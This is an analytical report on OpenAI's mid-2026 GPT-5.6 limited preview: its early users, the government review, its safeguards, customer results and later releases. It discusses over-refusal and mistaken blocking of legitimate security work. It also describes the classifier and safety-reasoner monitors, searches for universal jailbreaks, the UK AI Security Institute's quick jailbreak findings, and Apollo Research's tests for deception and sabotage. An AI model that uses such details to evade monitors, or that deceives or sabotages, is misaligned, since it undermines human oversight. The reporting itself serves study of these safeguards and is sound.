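Every is therefore a well-documented early user, but the same account is evidence that it was not in the first group. Parrott reported that Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, disliked going back to other models even when Anthropic's Fable was available. Fable 5 was off the market until some days after 26 June, so Every must still have lacked Sol after the first group's access began.

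The company seems to have got Sol back shortly before the public did. Parrott's review, published on 8 July, described Sol as a tool the staff were using and covered a new desktop app that OpenAI was about to release. She did not say when access had returned or on what terms.

Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, had a similar experience. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* quoted a post in which he said that Sol had made him use its computer skills far more, and that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing it. Axios did not report when or why he lost access.

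The date was probably around the start of the preview. On 27 June, Browne published a video about the launch whose title, according to the summary, includes the words "we can't use it". "We" could mean developers in general, so the title does not prove that his own access had ended. But he had used the model at some point before his post, and he was without it for at least part of the time before the general release.

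The government-requested limits are the most likely reason Browne lost access. The company Every lost access at about the same time and blamed the government review, and under OpenAI's rules, alpha testers did not automatically get access to the preview. Browne is not known to have given a reason. If this is right, he was not in the first group either.

OpenAI had let alpha testers outside the company use Sol for weeks, then withdrew it from at least some of them when the government asked for a limited release. This somewhat weakens the security case for the restrictions, because outsiders had already used the model without any known customer-by-customer review by the government. But OpenAI had chosen these testers and could cut them off, as it did with Every. It has not said how many there were or whether they had the same safeguards as the preview partners.

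### Other reported early testers

Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the design software company MagicPath AI, wrote on X just before the general release that he had been testing the model "for months". The preview had lasted less than two weeks by then, so if this is accurate, he must have started as an alpha tester, and earlier than Every's staff did. He may have been exaggerating or had an earlier version. It is unclear from his post, as Axios quoted it, whether his access continued after 26 June.

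The investor Matt Shumer wrote that Anthropic's Fable was better than Sol on almost every task he had tried. Axios quoted him before the public could use Sol, so he was an early user, but there is no evidence of when he ran his tests or which organization's access he used, if any.

Only organizations could join the preview, so Schirano, Browne and the other individuals who tried the model early could not have been trusted partners in a personal capacity. MagicPath AI or T3 Chat could in principle have been one.

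Claire Vo, who hosts the podcast *How I AI*, probably had early access too. She opened her release-day review, *My GPT-5.6 Sol Benchmark & 4 Game-Changing Workflows (vs. Fable)* (Vo, 2026), by announcing that Sol "is back", which suggests that she had used it before and lost access. The review also compares five models and describes several finished projects, which would have been a lot of work for a single day. But Vo did not say when she first used Sol, so her early access remains an assumption.

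The evidence for three other people is weaker. In the personal newsletter *GPT 5.6 release*, ndurner (2026) named Ethan Mollick, Derya Unutmaz and Peter Gostev as members of the "select group" with preview access, but gave no evidence. ndurner may have inferred this from early posts about the model, which is unsafe because people who posted early could have been alpha testers instead.

Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had views on Sol by release day. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* quoted his opinion that Sol and Fable had opened a large gap over other models. The newsletter passed on Gostev's advice about Sol's settings and speed options, which suggests hands-on use. The newsletter's statement is the only evidence for Unutmaz, an immunologist.

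Platformer also quoted Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box; Mitchell Hashimoto, founder of the software company HashiCorp; and Dylan Field, chief executive of Figma. It wrote that people with early access were generally enthusiastic, but named only Every as having had it. Levie's and Hashimoto's comparisons read as though they had used Sol for more than a few hours, but that is not enough to show that they had it before 9 July. Figma's inclusion among OpenAI's testimonials is better evidence that the company had early access than Field's comment is.

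The table brings the names together. None of them reaches the grade of confirmed.

| Name | Evidence | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Its president described early tests | OpenAI | Early user |
| Lovable | Its co-founder reported results from its product; based in Sweden | OpenAI | Early user |
| Qodo, Notion, Cognition, Rogo, Ramp, Shopify, Cisco, Clio, Balyasny, Basis | Listed in the same set of testimonials as Cursor | OpenAI, in Tabbit's copy | Early users |
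| ModelML, Triple Whale, PlayCo, Canva, Microsoft, Base44, Legora, Figma | Listed among "early customers" with Lovable | OpenAI, in Tabbit's copy | Early users |
| METR, SecureBio | Ran outside safety tests | *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* | Early users, as safety testers |
| Irregular, UK AI Security Institute | Ran outside safety tests | OpenAI's system card | Early users, as safety testers |
| Every | Used Sol for about a month, then lost access in late June | Parrott | Early user, probably not in the first group |
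| Theo Browne (T3 Chat) | Used Sol and lost access, probably around 26 June | Axios; YouTube Summaries | Early user, probably not in the first group |
| Pietro Schirano (MagicPath AI) | Said he had tested it "for months" | Axios | Early user |
| Matt Shumer | Compared it with Fable before public release | Axios | Early user |
| Claire Vo | Wrote on release day that Sol "is back" | Vo | Assumed |
| Ethan Mollick | Named in a newsletter; commented around release day | ndurner; Platformer | Assumed |
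| Peter Gostev | Named in a newsletter, which also cited his advice on settings | ndurner | Assumed |
| Derya Unutmaz | Named in a newsletter | ndurner | Assumed |
| Aaron Levie (Box), Mitchell Hashimoto | Commented around release day | Platformer | Assumed |
| Amazon, Cerebras | Supplied, or were due to supply, ways of running Sol | NDTV; OpenAI | Assumed |

### The size of the group compared with Anthropic's

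The first group of roughly 20 partners was much smaller than the group the government cleared for Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the same day, which included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

Differences in cyber capability do not explain why Anthropic's list was longer. Mythos 5 had outscored Sol on ExploitBench, so Anthropic's list should have been shorter if officials had based the number of users on such test results alone.

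The companies' different positions may explain more. Anthropic was restoring a model it had withdrawn, and selected partners had already used an earlier Mythos model, which may have made them easier for officials to approve. OpenAI was launching a new model, and its 20 partners were only a starting figure. No official has publicly given either explanation.

The totals may also cover different kinds of organizations. Anthropic's includes federal agencies, but the reports on GPT-5.6 do not establish whether OpenAI's does. Anthropic's larger total still suggests that the government had no general limit of about 20 users for models this capable. Any such limit was more likely specific to OpenAI's launch.

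## What the partners used the model for

There appears to be no public record of what the partners did with GPT-5.6 during the limited preview. The closest evidence comes from the 20 companies OpenAI quoted on 9 July, though none is confirmed to have been one of the partners. These companies tried the model mainly for coding, financial and legal research, and making documents and designs. OpenAI did say more about how partners could use the models and what it hoped to learn from them.

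### Access through the API and Codex

Partners could use Sol, Terra and Luna through the API, Codex or both, depending on their approval, but not in ChatGPT. OpenAI required both an approved account and an approved organization or workspace. It warned that the models might not work if a connection seemed to come from an unsupported country, as can happen with a VPN. The company listed the same prices for the preview as it later charged the public, so partners apparently paid for their use, though individual agreements may have differed.

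OpenAI had no general rule on whether partners could put GPT-5.6 into products for their own customers, and referred them to their existing agreements and account representatives. If some agreements allowed it, far more people may have used the model than a list of 20 organizations suggests, perhaps without knowing it. No report describes a partner offering the model to its customers during the preview. Lovable had GPT-5.6 in its product by 9 July, but may have added it only that day.

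### The report about Amazon Bedrock

Before the launch, Bloomberg's anonymous source said that "a path" to the model would run through Amazon's Bedrock platform. Other outlets made the claim stronger when they repeated it. The summary above the story on NDTV described all 20 partners' access as running through Bedrock. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Bloomberg had reported that the partners already had access that way. On launch day, The Next Web reported that Sol was available on Bedrock.

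When OpenAI launched the preview, it named only the API and Codex as ways to access the model. Amazon's (2026) list of OpenAI releases on Bedrock first shows GPT-5.6 on 9 July, as a general release. AWS's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the launch date as 13 July, and the limited preview was over by either date.

OpenAI and Amazon may have dropped the Bedrock plan before the launch, or opened the route to a few customers without announcing it. Amazon's list includes a limited preview of other OpenAI models in April, so the lack of a June entry is weak evidence against a Bedrock preview. The source may instead have meant Codex, which Amazon made more widely available on Bedrock in June. In that case, a partner might have used Codex through its Amazon account. No source reports this, so the API and Codex remain the only confirmed routes.

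### What OpenAI wanted to learn

OpenAI said the preview would help it find out whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether "legitimate users can still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". It also planned to use feedback to improve how the safeguards interpreted the context of a request.

The partners were better placed to find problems in normal work than to test the safeguards against misuse. Few of these vetted customers were likely to attempt an attack, so two weeks without an incident would have been weak evidence that the safeguards could withstand determined attackers. But a partner's programmers could quickly notice if the model stopped in the middle of a routine task.

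### How the safeguards could stop a request

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests, then added automated checks in case it answered anyway. The OpenAI preview system card describes two kinds that ran while the model was working.

The first applied only to Sol and Terra. Small programs called activation classifiers monitored the model's internal activity for signs that it was about to produce something harmful. If they found any, the system paused the answer for a separate check of the content.

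All three models also had a two-stage review. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passed them to a "safety reasoner", another AI model that compared the response with a list of threats. If it classified the response as too dangerous, the system withheld it. A partner might therefore have seen a long delay or no answer. OpenAI told partners that either could mean additional safety checks were running.

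After repeated warnings, OpenAI could review a whole account and then monitor it more closely, tighten the blocking, restrict access or, in serious cases, ban the customer. Companies that served many users could label each user's traffic, which let OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the company.

Defensive security work could trigger these checks because it often begins the same way as an attack. A defender may need to reproduce a flaw to confirm that it is real and that a fix works. OpenAI's rules allowed debugging, security education and human-led searches for flaws. Outside Trusted Access for Cyber, they restricted large-scale automated searches for flaws and building exploits that combine several flaws.

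A security team could therefore be blocked for two reasons. The system might mistake permitted work for an attack, an error that partners' feedback could help OpenAI correct. Or the team might be doing legitimate work that the rules reserved for verified users. In that case, OpenAI would have to change the rules or give the team more access, because better classifiers would not help.

OpenAI's published figures only partly show how often either happened. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 81.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, but this figure doesn't measure how much legitimate work it blocked. In a separate test of harmless requests about advanced biology, Sol avoided unnecessary refusals 98.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. That test covered only the model's own refusals, not the automated checks that partners also had to get past.

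### Whether any partner had weaker safeguards

There is no evidence that any partner received a version with relaxed safeguards. Membership in Trusted Access for Cyber did not give access to GPT-5.6. In the preview system card, OpenAI described its trusted access programs as a way to reserve the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users once GPT-5.6 was broadly available. Both points suggest that partners used the model with its standard safeguards.

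OpenAI listed "differentiated access" among the safeguards in the preview but did not explain the term. It could mean that some partners had looser settings than others.

Some safety testers did use less restricted versions. SecureBio, for example, tested Sol with its biological content filters turned off.

### What changed by the general release

In the summary of an updated system card published on 9 July, OpenAI added that it was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It acknowledged that this could interfere with harmless work, but ChatGPT and Codex users could retry a prompt on a less capable model. The June card includes neither the tenfold figure nor the retry option.

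It is unclear whether OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview or only described them more fully in July. Mistaken blocks were still a problem at the general release, when OpenAI said it would keep working to reduce them. The tenfold figure is not a clear measure of how well the safeguards worked, because "potentially harmful" activity can include legitimate security work.

Between the two cards, the share of high-risk cyber cases the monitoring system caught fell from 81.6% to 80.6% overall, while the share of high-risk prompts it caught rose from 71.6% to 74.9%. The biology results were identical. OpenAI did not explain the differences, which are too small and mixed to show any effect of the preview.

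In the July card's account of the safeguards, OpenAI credited professional testers and the UK AI Security Institute with improvements, but attributed none to feedback from trusted partners. In its launch announcement the same day, OpenAI thanked partners for helping to "pressure-test defenses and strengthen safeguards", but named no resulting changes.

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after its discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). No published change can be traced to the partners' complaints, though these may well have led to fixes, since the partners' account representatives collected feedback privately.

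### Early customers' product tests

*OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 with better performance and reduced costs*, by the company EWM, reproduces all 20 customer quotes from OpenAI's July announcement, two of them without a name. The order of the companies in Tabbit's copy of the announcement suggests that those two came from Balyasny Asset Management and Triple Whale.

Twelve of the companies gave figures. Many were counts of tokens, which determine how much a customer pays, or of tool calls, in which the model uses other software.

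| Company | Task | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Building working apps | About 25% fewer steps, 35–48% fewer tool calls and 15% fewer stuck runs | Its "prior model" |
| Base44 | 30 conversations about building apps | 22% fewer input tokens, 23% fewer output tokens | GPT-5.5 |
| Qodo | Reviewing proposed code changes | Higher accuracy score, about a third of the tokens, about half the median response time | GPT-5.5 |
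| Notion | Running AI agents | Many did equally well on Terra at half the cost, with 16% fewer tokens | GPT-5.5 |
| Rogo | Financial research | Quality up 6.2 points, answer accuracy up 3.6 points | GPT-5.5 |
| Balyasny (probably) | Financial research | 1.72 times as token-efficient; 88% on questions needing several steps | Not stated |
| Clio | Legal research and business law | 14% fewer tokens, with better quality | Not stated |
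| Legora | Legal work | Better or equal on 5 of 7 tasks | Not stated |
| Model ML | Slide decks for 20 client workflows | 39% fewer tokens per deck | Anthropic's Fable |
| Canva | Slides | About 1.6 times as token-efficient | Unnamed competing models |
| Triple Whale (probably) | Seven web design tasks | 4.4 out of 5 | GPT-5.5 (4.0), "Claude 4.8" (3.5) |
| PlayCo | Building game scenes | 63.5% fewer tokens, 50.1% fewer model turns | GPT-5.6 calling tools directly |

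The results are stronger evidence that GPT-5.6 was efficient than that it did better work. Base44 reported clear token savings but called the model only "competitive" on some kinds of work. Legora's result implies that GPT-5.6 did worse on two of the seven tasks. Lovable's quote is ambiguous because the 15% could refer to an increase in successful projects as well as the drop in stuck runs.

PlayCo's result measures the effect of a new feature, Programmatic Tool Calling, which lets the model write a short program to run its tools and filter the results. Both sides of the comparison used GPT-5.6, so the savings don't show how it compared with older models. Rogo also used the feature and reported the same quality with 24% fewer output tokens and 28% less time. Clio reported cutting the tokens in its prompts by 38%. OpenAI did not mention the feature when it announced the preview, so these companies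 may have been testing an unreleased part of the API as well as the models.

The other eight companies gave no figures. Cursor called GPT-5.6 one of the strongest models it had tested on CursorBench, its coding benchmark, and Cognition praised the model's performance and cost in coding agents. An engineer at Shopify used it in Codex to research, plan and write code in stages, and found that it followed instructions better than GPT-5.5.

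An engineer at Ramp said GPT-5.6 could inspect live systems, find faults, change code and check the results. Cisco praised its reports and diagrams, and Basis praised its work on complex accounting. Microsoft tested it on creating files in Microsoft 365, and Figma used it to turn designs into interactive prototypes.

### Limits of the customer results

OpenAI selected these quotes to promote a product, so a company with disappointing results was unlikely to be included. Most of the companies used their own tests, which outsiders may not be able to repeat. The quotes don't include test dates, so some of the work may have happened during the alpha test.

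Notion, Basis and Model ML named Sol as the model they tested, but most of the others referred only to GPT-5.6, which could also mean Terra or Luna.

Missing settings also matter, because settings alone could make a bigger difference than most of the gains the customers reported. In a later guide for developers, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, with the standard setup. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history, Sol scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

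Early users whom OpenAI did not quote gave more mixed reviews. Simon Willison, an independent developer who had early access on terms he did not describe, found Sol "very competent" but no better than Fable on his complex coding tasks. Axios reported that some testers considered Fable more intelligent and GPT-5.6 more reliable for everyday work. Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, held a similar view.

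These opinions are consistent with the testimonials. Most customers who named a comparison compared Sol with GPT-5.5, so their testimonials showed an improvement over OpenAI's previous model. Only Model ML reported a comparison with Fable.

### Safety testing was separate

Several groups tested GPT-5.6's safety before or during the preview. Their work is much better documented than the partners' and is easy to confuse with it.

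OpenAI used its own models to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The search used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, a common measure of AI computing power. The best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks on CyberGym at first, and none after OpenAI added further protections. OpenAI had published these results by the first day of the preview, so the partners had no part in them.

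Four private security testing firms also looked for jailbreaks, starting on 3 June. OpenAI let them see the safety monitor's reasoning and how the classifiers labeled each request, neither of which a real attacker could see. OpenAI said it had addressed all their findings before the general release.

The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and produced the most worrying results. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These results are much stronger evidence about misuse than vetted partners could have provided through normal work.

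Other outside testers mainly examined what the model could do and how it behaved. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and Sol solved 19. One flaw it found let people with read-only access change and delete data in a widely used database. METR tested Sol on software tasks, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. OpenAI included their results in the June system card, so these tests also took place before the preview.

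The US government's testing, including the work by CAISI, was separate from the partners' use as well.

### Cyber defense and scientific research

No public evidence shows a trusted partner using GPT-5.6 for cyber defense or scientific research during the preview. None of the 20 customer quotes describes either. Cisco sells security products, but its quote is about research and design work. Qodo's code reviews might have caught security flaws, though the company did not report testing for them. The research at Rogo and Balyasny was financial.

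This leaves a gap between the documented uses and the June 2 executive order's aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Some partners may have done security work privately, but unless they had special settings, the safeguards would have limited large-scale searches for flaws, where a stronger model might have helped most.

Amazon was the first named customer with a documented defensive use. On 11 August, it announced that its eligible customers could use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, and a version of Sol with safeguards adjusted for defenders. Amazon's security teams were already using both to find and fix flaws, but the company did not say when they had started.

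## How access widened after the first group

When OpenAI launched the preview on Friday 26 June, it expected to admit more companies the following week, including some outside the United States. Its first announced expansion came on the evening of Tuesday 7 July, two days before the general release.

### The week of 29 June

OpenAI planned to add companies between 29 June and 3 July and may have done so, but it does not appear to have announced any additions, and no news report names a new partner or gives the number that joined. The only later count is Stan's figure of about 20 partners on 8 July, which may just repeat the launch figure.

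OpenAI announced on 7 July that it was expanding access globally "now", which is also weak evidence that few foreign organizations had joined by then. The evidence is weak because OpenAI could have admitted a few in the first week and many more in the second.

If OpenAI added companies before 7 July, the government probably reviewed them too. Altman had described the approvals as customer by customer, and OpenAI's help page did not exempt companies added later. No report suggests that officials dropped the review before then.

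Foreign organizations may have been the hardest to add, since officials had reportedly removed a handful of them from OpenAI's first list.

### CAISI's tests and the reported go-ahead

OpenAI said on launch day that the government supported its plan for a broad release if further testing raised no concerns, Axios reported. The length of the preview therefore depended partly on the government's tests.

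CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, ran tests during the preview, according to Axios' anonymous source. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, and they were still there on 7 July in case officials had questions. The source did not describe the tests or their results.

Axios reported that Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He told CNBC that officials were looking for potential problems in new models. He did not name any problem they had found. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* noted that it was not publicly known whether OpenAI had changed the models themselves before release, and the company did not answer the outlet's questions. Altman's "many changes" could therefore refer to the models, the safeguards or the release plan.

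On 7 July, Axios' source said that the administration had given OpenAI approval. Stan attributed the decision specifically to the Commerce Department. That is plausible because the department took part in the testing, but no official confirmed it, and the White House denied that OpenAI needed permission.

Axios linked the go-ahead to the tests and to meetings between OpenAI and officials. There are no reports that officials asked how the trusted partners had used the model or waited for the partners' feedback.

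### From a global preview to general release

Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced on X that all three GPT-5.6 models would launch publicly that Thursday. It added, "We're expanding preview access globally now."

This seems to have been a final, larger round of early access. The word "preview" implies that the models were not yet open to everyone, and "globally" implies that OpenAI no longer had to limit the preview to American organizations. OpenAI did not say how many organizations it added or how it chose them. The government probably did not review each one, because the public was due to get the models two days later.

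The day before the public release, Hall noted in *OpenAI shares update on GPT-5.6 availability after holding back release* that the announcement left it unclear whether people outside the United States would be included, although Altman had said in June that OpenAI was working toward a global release.

The expansion may explain how the staff of Every, who had lost Sol in late June, were using it again by 8 July. It also makes early use weaker evidence that someone was in the first group, because a person who had the model on 8 July could have received it only the night before.

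The general release on 9 July was global, according to Notebookcheck (2026). People could use GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but they needed at least the paid Plus plan to use Sol in ChatGPT. Android Authority reported that access in ChatGPT and Codex might take 24 hours to reach everyone. Customers no longer needed an invitation or an OpenAI account representative, and individuals could use the models for the first time since the preview began.

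### What the first group gained

The length of the first group's head start depends on which group it is compared with. The figures below count from 26 June, so they overstate the head start of any partner whose account OpenAI activated later.

| Later users | When they got access | First group's head start |
|---|---|---|
| Companies added in the week after launch, if there were any | 29 June to 3 July | 3 to 7 days |
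| Organizations added in the global expansion | From the evening of 7 July | 11 days or slightly more |
| The public | 9 to 10 July | 13 to 14 days |

During early access, a software company could test GPT-5.6 on its own tasks, find which of the three models was cheapest for each job, and adapt its product before most competitors could start. Partners could also tell OpenAI which safeguards blocked their work while it was still adjusting them.

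The partners' two weeks of exclusive access to a leading model probably gave them less of an advantage than it might seem, because some alpha testers had already used GPT-5.6 for a month or more. A company that had tested the model in May or June and then lost access could have done much of the same preparation.

Companies outside the preview also had a strong alternative for most of that period. Anthropic's Fable 5, which some early users preferred to Sol, returned to the market within days of OpenAI's launch. A company without Sol therefore did not have to use a much weaker model for ordinary business work, though it may have paid more.

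Fable was a poor substitute for Sol in cybersecurity because Anthropic had blocked it from such tasks. A trusted partner could have gained more from early access in this field, at least for work that Sol's safeguards allowed, such as reviewing code and writing fixes.

### The August framework

OpenAI had presented the June arrangement as a stopgap until the government finished the voluntary framework required by the June 2 executive order. On August 3, a White House official said the administration had completed the framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

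Officials presented the finished version to companies at the White House the next day. According to Nolan (2026), attendees included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies there agreed to the arrangement. They left without a copy, and Axios reported in September that officials had not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so companies were relying largely on memory.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from people briefed at those meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. The government's review can last up to 30 days, and during that time only a limited number of employees may use the model. It must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who accesses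 it.

These rules cover how a model is handled during the review. It is not publicly known whether the framework also has rules for choosing the trusted partners who would get the model next. Axios had expected the framework to identify those partners, but after the meetings it could not establish who would qualify.

The question seems to have remained open for the companies too. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that companies did not know after the briefing who would have access to models or how long a review would take. A month later, sources gave Axios a similar list of unknowns. "Access" in these reports could mean access for government reviewers, so they do not prove that the framework has no rules on outside partners, but they do suggest that companies had no clear procedure to follow.

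The secrecy could also reduce how many developers take part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Officials said they would hold a public event about the framework later in August. In September, Axios was still relying on unnamed sources for the framework's contents, and a White House official said only that work with industry to implement it was continuing. There is no sign that the government had published the framework by early December.

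Even a developer that joins the framework may not have to let the government help choose its early users. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says developers "may" select partners jointly with the government, and lists this separately from giving the government access. On that reading, a company could submit a model for testing and still choose its partners alone. The final framework may be stricter, but requiring joint selection would be hard to reconcile with the order's voluntary terms.

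### OpenAI's own program for cyber defenders

In August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders, and divided it into two tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers Sol without OpenAI's automated cyber checks. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for tasks such as confirming that an exploit works.

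Admission to Red matters far more for building exploits than admission to Blue. In tests using requests for advanced cybersecurity work, the ordinary version of Sol responded to 1.5%, the Blue version to 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Removing the outer checks made little difference, presumably because OpenAI had also trained Sol itself to refuse such requests.

OpenAI also let some members, including Cisco, IBM and CrowdStrike, build the models into security products and services for their own customers, so organizations with no direct relationship with OpenAI could benefit too. OpenAI later promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical help for what it called "frontline defenders". The subsidies lower the cost of access but do not by themselves give anyone a new model earlier.

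Verified security workers did not automatically get access to the GPT-5.6 preview in June. By September, membership in one of OpenAI's security programs had become a main way to get early access to its next major model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, a level Sol had not reached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, describes how Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench.

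If officials had based restrictions on cyber capability alone, the case for limiting access to a list of approved customers would have been stronger for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI did stagger the release in two ways.

OpenAI wrote in its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that "a limited set of organizations" would get the model that day, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it over the following days. OpenAI did not identify the organizations there, but Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that they belonged to OpenAI's Daybreak Access program. A later version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT* confirms that the model reached paid plans.

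The second concerned Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, which the ordinary version refuses to use. OpenAI gave these to a small group of alpha testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue afterward. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said the testers were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity. OpenAI again declined to name the organizations.

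These testers fit the executive order's stated purpose better than the known early users of GPT-5.6 do. But OpenAI also let ordinary business customers try Astra before its release. The announcement quotes the legal software company Harvey, the trading firm Jane Street and Cognition, which makes coding agents. OpenAI had also quoted Cognition about GPT-5.6.

OpenAI did not mention a government-reviewed list of users in the release announcement, in *Path to Astra*, or in *Safety overview* (2026), its launch-day summary of the model's safety tests. It attributed the delays and the limits on access to its own Preparedness Framework and to strengthening its safeguards.

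That silence is fairly good evidence that the June arrangement was not repeated, because OpenAI had shown in June that it was willing to make such a request public. But it is not proof. By September, OpenAI had agreed to a framework that the government was keeping private, and officials could have commented on the Astra list under it without either side saying so. These documents do not show whether the government reviewed Astra itself under the framework.

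### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November without announcing a preview for selected organizations. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both models became available that day in ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's agent for office tasks), Codex and the API. Users on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could start immediately. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the same three products.

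Trusted partners therefore had no public head start like the one they had with GPT-5.6. OpenAI may still have let testers or government officials use the new models before the release, as it did with Sol in the weeks before 26 June.
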